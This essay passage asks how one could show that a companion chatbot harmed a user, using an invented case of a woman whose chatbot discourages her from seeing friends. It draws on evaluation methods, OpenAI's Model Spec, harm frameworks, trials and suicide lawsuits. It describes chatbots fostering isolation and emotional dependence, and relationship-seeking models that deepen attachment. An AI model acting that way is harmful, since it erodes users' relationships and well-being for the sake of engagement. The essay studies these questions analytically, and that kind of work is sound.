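Berlin and Swanda's method could not detect a mistake that all the models share, because it looks for gaps in a policy by finding cases where the models disagree. Berlin and Swanda use models from several companies to reduce this risk, but concede that models of the same generation may share biases. An evaluator should therefore have people label some of the replies that all the AI judges agree on. On the rule about encouraging human relationships, which is the closest to Joan's case, pairs of people agreed 85% of the time, and each of the three AI judges agreed with people 77.5% of the time.

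### Rules and judgement in OpenAI's Model Spec

While Berlin and Swanda made their rules longer, OpenAI has cut many rules from the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. An earlier version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, included default guidance on formatting and conversational style. The October 2026 revision removed much of the detailed style guidance and organised the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

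The two approaches are compatible, because a policy for labelling replies serves a different purpose from a guide to writing them. The revised Spec also keeps firm safety boundaries, but Joan's conversation is far from the dangers they usually cover, so the broader values matter more in her case.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as partly attending to the circumstances of those affected. Suppose a chatbot simply supports Joan's wish to stay in. One evaluator could cite the Spec on agency and approve because the reply respects her choice, while another could cite it on care and object because the reply neglects her friendships.

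Rules never anticipate everything, which is a good reason to rely on judgement. Suppose a chatbot asks Joan every evening to tell it about her day before she tells anyone else. The chatbot would comply with the invented policy on isolation, because no invitation has come up for it to discourage her from accepting. A model that understood why friendships matter might avoid making this request without a specific rule. The company could add a rule after each failure, but Berlin and Swanda warn that current models may struggle to follow some policies as the lists of exceptions grow.

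Outsiders find it harder to show that a model has departed from its specification when the specification asks for a quality such as care than when it sets a specific rule. They can check a formatting rule by looking at the reply. To check for care, they first have to define it, and their result then shows only whether the model met their definition. If the model fails, the company can answer that it used its judgement and that the evaluator has misunderstood what care requires.

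OpenAI could make this easier by publishing its verdicts on difficult cases before anyone tests the model. If it had already said whether a reply like the one Joan received on Friday was acceptable, anyone could compare the model's behaviour with that verdict, whatever they thought of companion chatbots. The revised Spec has new examples, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that several considerations already settle many of them, so they do not show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

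OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story. OpenAI used AI-generated, expert-reviewed prompts to test how well its models followed an earlier version, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. If OpenAI published the prompts, labelling rules and judges behind its current assessment, outsiders could measure the remaining gap and debate particular rulings.

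## Showing that a person was harmed

Labeling every reply from Joan's chatbot correctly would still not show whether the chatbot harmed her. To show that it did, her sister would have to establish five things.

| What she must show | In Joan's case | Fact or value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | The chatbot discouraged Joan from seeing her friends for three months | Fact |
| The person's condition | Joan sees her friends once a month and says she is happy | Fact, though someone has to choose what to measure |
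| The baseline | Her life with no chatbot, or with one that encouraged her to go to dinner | Choosing the comparison is partly a value judgement, but what would have happened is a question of fact |
| The causal link | The chatbot's replies, and not only her new job, explain the difference | Fact |
| That the difference counts as harm | Seeing her friends less makes her life worse | Value judgement |

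The disputed step varies from case to case. If a man dies after a chatbot advises him about his medicines, nobody doubts that his death is a harm, so people will argue about whether the advice caused it. In Joan's case, people also dispute whether the outcome was a harm.

### The CSET AI Harm Framework

Researchers who collect reports of AI incidents have to go through these steps repeatedly, usually from only a few news articles. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) offer them a framework developed at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In this framework, an AI harm has four components: an entity such as a person, company or place; a harm event or harm issue; an AI system; and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

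A harm event is one in which harm definitely happened, while a harm issue is one in which it did not happen but reasonably could have. If a self-driving car fails to recognise a red light, the failure is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian and a harm issue if the junction is empty. If a pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, which Hoffmann and Frase treat as a more urgent kind of issue.

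The AI system does not have to be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would have been avoided if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI played no part in the crash, so this was not an AI harm. When a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the death was an AI harm because the car's software had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians.

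This test resembles the counterfactual account of harm and has the same problem with preemption, as in the case of the poisoner who could have used a library book. It also allows two baselines, Joan's life if the chatbot had "not been involved" and her life if it had behaved differently. These may differ, and the framework does not specify which takes priority.

Hoffmann and Frase also divide harms into tangible ones, such as a broken arm or lost income, and intangible ones, such as psychological harm or unequal treatment. A third party can verify a tangible harm, even afterward. With an intangible harm, such as a child's distress at a violent video, an observer might see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself.

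CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to show the game. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

The division is useful for sorting records, but it combines the question of whether others can observe a change with the question of whether they agree that it is bad. Joan's missed dinners are easy to count, but people disagree about whether they are a harm. Almost everyone agrees that severe depression is bad, even though it is harder to observe.

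### What happened when CSET applied it

Hoffmann and Frase used the framework to classify around 70 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public archive based mostly on English-language news. Anyone using the framework must first adapt it by defining "AI" and choosing which harms to record. For this archive, Hoffmann and Frase counted any physical injury, even scraped skin, as tangible harm. They recorded three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

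They left psychological harm for possible later editions, although the York group would treat it as a matter of safety. Annotators using this version would probably record no harm in Joan's case, even if a newspaper had published her whole story. They also stopped separating events from issues for intangible harms because the reports rarely contained enough detail. As a result, a record of unequal treatment in this dataset does not show whether anyone experienced it or only might have.

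The exercise shows that people can sort incidents in a consistent format with documented definitions. It cannot show how common each harm is, because the archive over-represents incidents that journalists find newsworthy. For example, journalists are unlikely to report on a user who slowly loses touch with her friends.

### Severity ratings from incomplete records

Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work, and later research suggests why it is hard to rate. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently, and attributes this to incomplete information and uncertainty about the facts. Its summary of the study gives no rate of disagreement, so it is weak evidence about the size of the problem.

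Vague reports are a plausible explanation for disagreement among curators. If a report says that a delivery robot "injured" a man, one curator may imagine a bruise and another a broken hip. A hospital record would settle that, but it would not help curators who know exactly what happened and disagree about whether losing a month's pay is worse than a month of anxiety.

To cope with such records, Vei and colleagues propose using only the order of severity. Annotators might agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing how much worse. The researchers took 816 annotations of incidents from another public archive, AIAAIC, in which experts had recorded the type of harm and who was affected. They rank the affected groups by severity from 1 to $M$. For each type of harm, they then plot a curve from the share of annotations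 that falls on each group, and use the area under it as the score. If straight lines join the points on the curve, the area is

$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\bar r - \tfrac{1}{2}}{M}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rank of the groups affected. A higher score means that a type of harm falls more on the groups ranked as most severely affected. Political and physical harms scored highest, and Vei and colleagues report that the order of harm types stayed stable when they added noise to the annotations or changed the severity ranking.

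The method still assumes that the ranks are evenly spaced. Suppose businesses rank 1, adults 2 and children 3. If every harm of one type falls on adults, the average rank is 2 and the score is 0.5. If half fall on businesses and half on children, the score is also 0.5. The scores match only because the formula treats the step from businesses to adults as equal to the step from adults to children, the kind of assumption Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid.

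A bigger limitation for individual cases is that the severity scale ranks groups of people rather than what happened to them. In this example, a child's scraped knee would rank above an adult's broken leg. A regulator might use the scores to decide which types of harm to investigate first, but the scores would not help anyone judge how badly off Joan is.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

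Incident reports are only one kind of evidence, and each kind bears on different steps of the proof.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | That someone has linked a system to a bad outcome | Whether the account is complete, and what caused the outcome |
| Self-report | How a person feels and what she wants | What her life would otherwise have been like, and any harm she has not noticed |
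| Clinical diagnosis | That her condition meets published criteria for an illness | What caused it, and any loss that falls short of illness |
| Validated scale | How lonely or dependent she is compared with other people or her earlier self | What caused the score, and how much it matters |
| Randomised trial | The average effect of one condition compared with another | Whether it affected a particular person |
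| Court finding | That one side proved its claim to a legal standard | Any harm that the law does not cover |

Joan can report her own mood better than anyone else can, but she is much less reliable about its cause, because she has not lived through the same three months without the chatbot. A diagnosis would add little, since nothing suggests that she is ill.

Scales allow finer comparisons, but the choice of scale matters. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a joint trial in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used separate questionnaires for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Someone like Joan could score low on loneliness and high on emotional dependence, and a researcher who used only the loneliness scale would conclude that she was doing fine.

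### A randomised trial of giving up AI

In the most informative recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

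Before, during and at the end of the two weeks, participants completed surveys that included the UCLA scale, an established loneliness questionnaire. On most other days they reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had socialised. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations of the starting scores.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
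|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |

The effect on loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state, general psychological well-being or time spent working. Two weeks after the trial, among the 442 people who answered a further survey, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, so the result does not show that the benefit lasts once people return to their old habits.

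In just under 8% of the 14-day group's written answers, participants said they had turned to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes. About 42% of the answers described better social interactions, but a similar share described little or no change. Relative to the one-day group, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer than among newer users. The number of minutes a day they had used AI made no detectable difference.

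There are several reasons for caution:

- Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks. They may have made a special effort to see people, or expected to feel less lonely and answered accordingly. Having the control group abstain for a day reduces this problem but cannot remove it.
- More people dropped out of the one-day group. About 26% of them missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the other group, who could earn a much larger bonus. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers.
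- Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group stayed off AI throughout. The effect of complete abstention may therefore be somewhat larger.
- They designed the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness. Another team should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figure.

The trial also differs from Joan's case. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. The trial compared using AI assistants with using none, so it didn't test a chatbot that encourages people to see their friends.

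People saw more of others, but their overall mood did not detectably improve. As in Joan's case, how much benefit these results show therefore depends partly on which theory of well-being one accepts.

### Evidence about companions

Evidence closer to Joan's case is mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the report on the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But while the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The same doubt applies to the finding in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction.

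The researchers did assign conversation type at random. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Judging whether personal conversations were harmful or beneficial overall would require deciding how to weigh loneliness against emotional dependence.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games for three weeks. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes a 21-day trial of this design with 183 participants, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. A company could fairly cite this result against the claim that companion chatbots are inherently addictive, but a word-game habit is less likely than a chatbot habit to replace a friend.

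*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports more worrying results from a much larger set of trials, with 3,534 participants. The researchers adjusted models to seek relationships with users to different degrees. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. If Joan's evenings with the chatbot followed this pattern, her wish to continue them would be weak evidence that they were good for her, since she could still want them after she had stopped enjoying them much.

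### From an average to one person

A trial can show that a chatbot harms some people on a given definition without showing whom. In the earlier invented example, 3,000 of the users who received discouraging replies lost at least half their contact with friends, and the replies accounted for a net 600 of them. If the replies never helped anyone keep in touch with friends, the chance that they caused the loss for a randomly chosen one of the 3,000 is

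$$\frac{600}{3000} = 0.2$$

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that her account is more likely true than not. None of the 3,000 could do this from the statistics alone, because each has only a 20% chance that the replies caused her loss. The statistics alone could be enough only if the replies more than doubled the rate of the loss among people who received them.

Details about a person can greatly change the probability that she was harmed. If Joan had accepted the dinner invitation before opening the app, then cancelled an hour later and repeated the chatbot's words to her friends, the probability would be well above 20%. If she had stopped answering their messages before she installed the app, it would be lower.

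### Lawsuits over deaths

Courts now face this problem when nobody disputes that the outcome was terrible. After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI negligently failed to warn users.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The company told the court that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

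The case is one of a group that San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman is handling together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a court order coordinated 12 cases in February 2026. In August, Schulman approved a team to lead the plaintiffs' side. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case the stricter rules on defective products would not apply.

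The litigation has therefore not yet produced a finding about what caused Raine's death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful death claims, and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct usually does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, though courts make an exception when two independent causes would each have been enough, as with the two gunmen.

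Under this test, Raine's earlier risk factors do not by themselves defeat his parents' claim, because a chatbot can contribute to the death of someone who was already vulnerable. But they do make it more likely that he would have died anyway. The 100 referrals to help are relevant, as is everything else that ChatGPT wrote to him. Both sides can see from the chat history what ChatGPT did, but not what Raine would have done without it, and no researcher could ethically run a trial to find out. A jury would have to rely on the timing of his messages, his earlier history and the opinions of clinicians.

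### Allegations, settlements and findings

Lawsuits, which news reports often cite as evidence that chatbots harm people, begin with allegations, some of which are much easier to check than others. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that in another of the San Francisco cases, a father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT. Anyone with the transcripts can check that number, but it would not show that the conversations led to the boy's death.

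Early court rulings can also be mistaken for findings about what caused a harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a wrongful death claim alleging that the companion app Character.AI had led to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the app could count as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not establish that the app caused the death, because at that stage a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

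A settlement does not establish that a person was harmed. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, and a family may accept because they cannot face years in court. The Character.AI settlements led to dismissals in October 2026. Moen (2026) reviewed court records for *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October.

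A ruling for OpenAI would not show that ChatGPT was harmless. If a court decided that ChatGPT was a service rather than a product, a product liability claim could fail even if the chatbot had contributed to a death. A jury should also find for OpenAI if it thought there was a 40% chance that the chatbot had contributed.

### If Joan is content but isolated

Joan would probably have no legal claim, but an investigator could settle much of the factual dispute about her. The chat history would show how often the chatbot discouraged her from going out, and whether she had already decided to stay in when it did. Her calendar would show whether she still saw her friends every week after starting the job but before installing the app. If she did, the job is a less likely explanation for her later cancelling. Her messages to friends would show the reasons she gave for cancelling.

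Joan could also give up the chatbot for two weeks to see whether she got in touch with her friends. A single two-week trial would be weak evidence, since a birthday party could change the result. Alternating two-week periods with and without the chatbot would help, but the effects of one period might carry over into the next. A trial comparing chatbots like hers with ones that encourage friendship would provide better evidence about the baseline her sister has in mind. Questionnaires could track whether Joan is lonely, depends on the chatbot, and still enjoys her evenings with it.

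Suppose the investigator does all this and finds that the replies cut Joan's contact with her friends from weekly to monthly. But she is not lonely, she enjoys her evenings as much as ever, and the evidence suggests she would have been no happier with the other chatbot. After rereading three months of messages, she says she would make the same choices again.

Joan's sister and the company would then agree on all the important facts. Hedonists and most desire theorists would conclude that the chatbot had not harmed Joan. Her sister could still believe that losing friends is bad for Joan even if Joan never feels the loss. A formal definition would not settle the disagreement, because the sister and the company would choose different default utilities.

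The investigator could check on Joan again in a year. If her friends had stopped inviting her and she had begun to miss them, even a hedonist would have some reason to agree with her sister. If she was still content, the disagreement would be unchanged.
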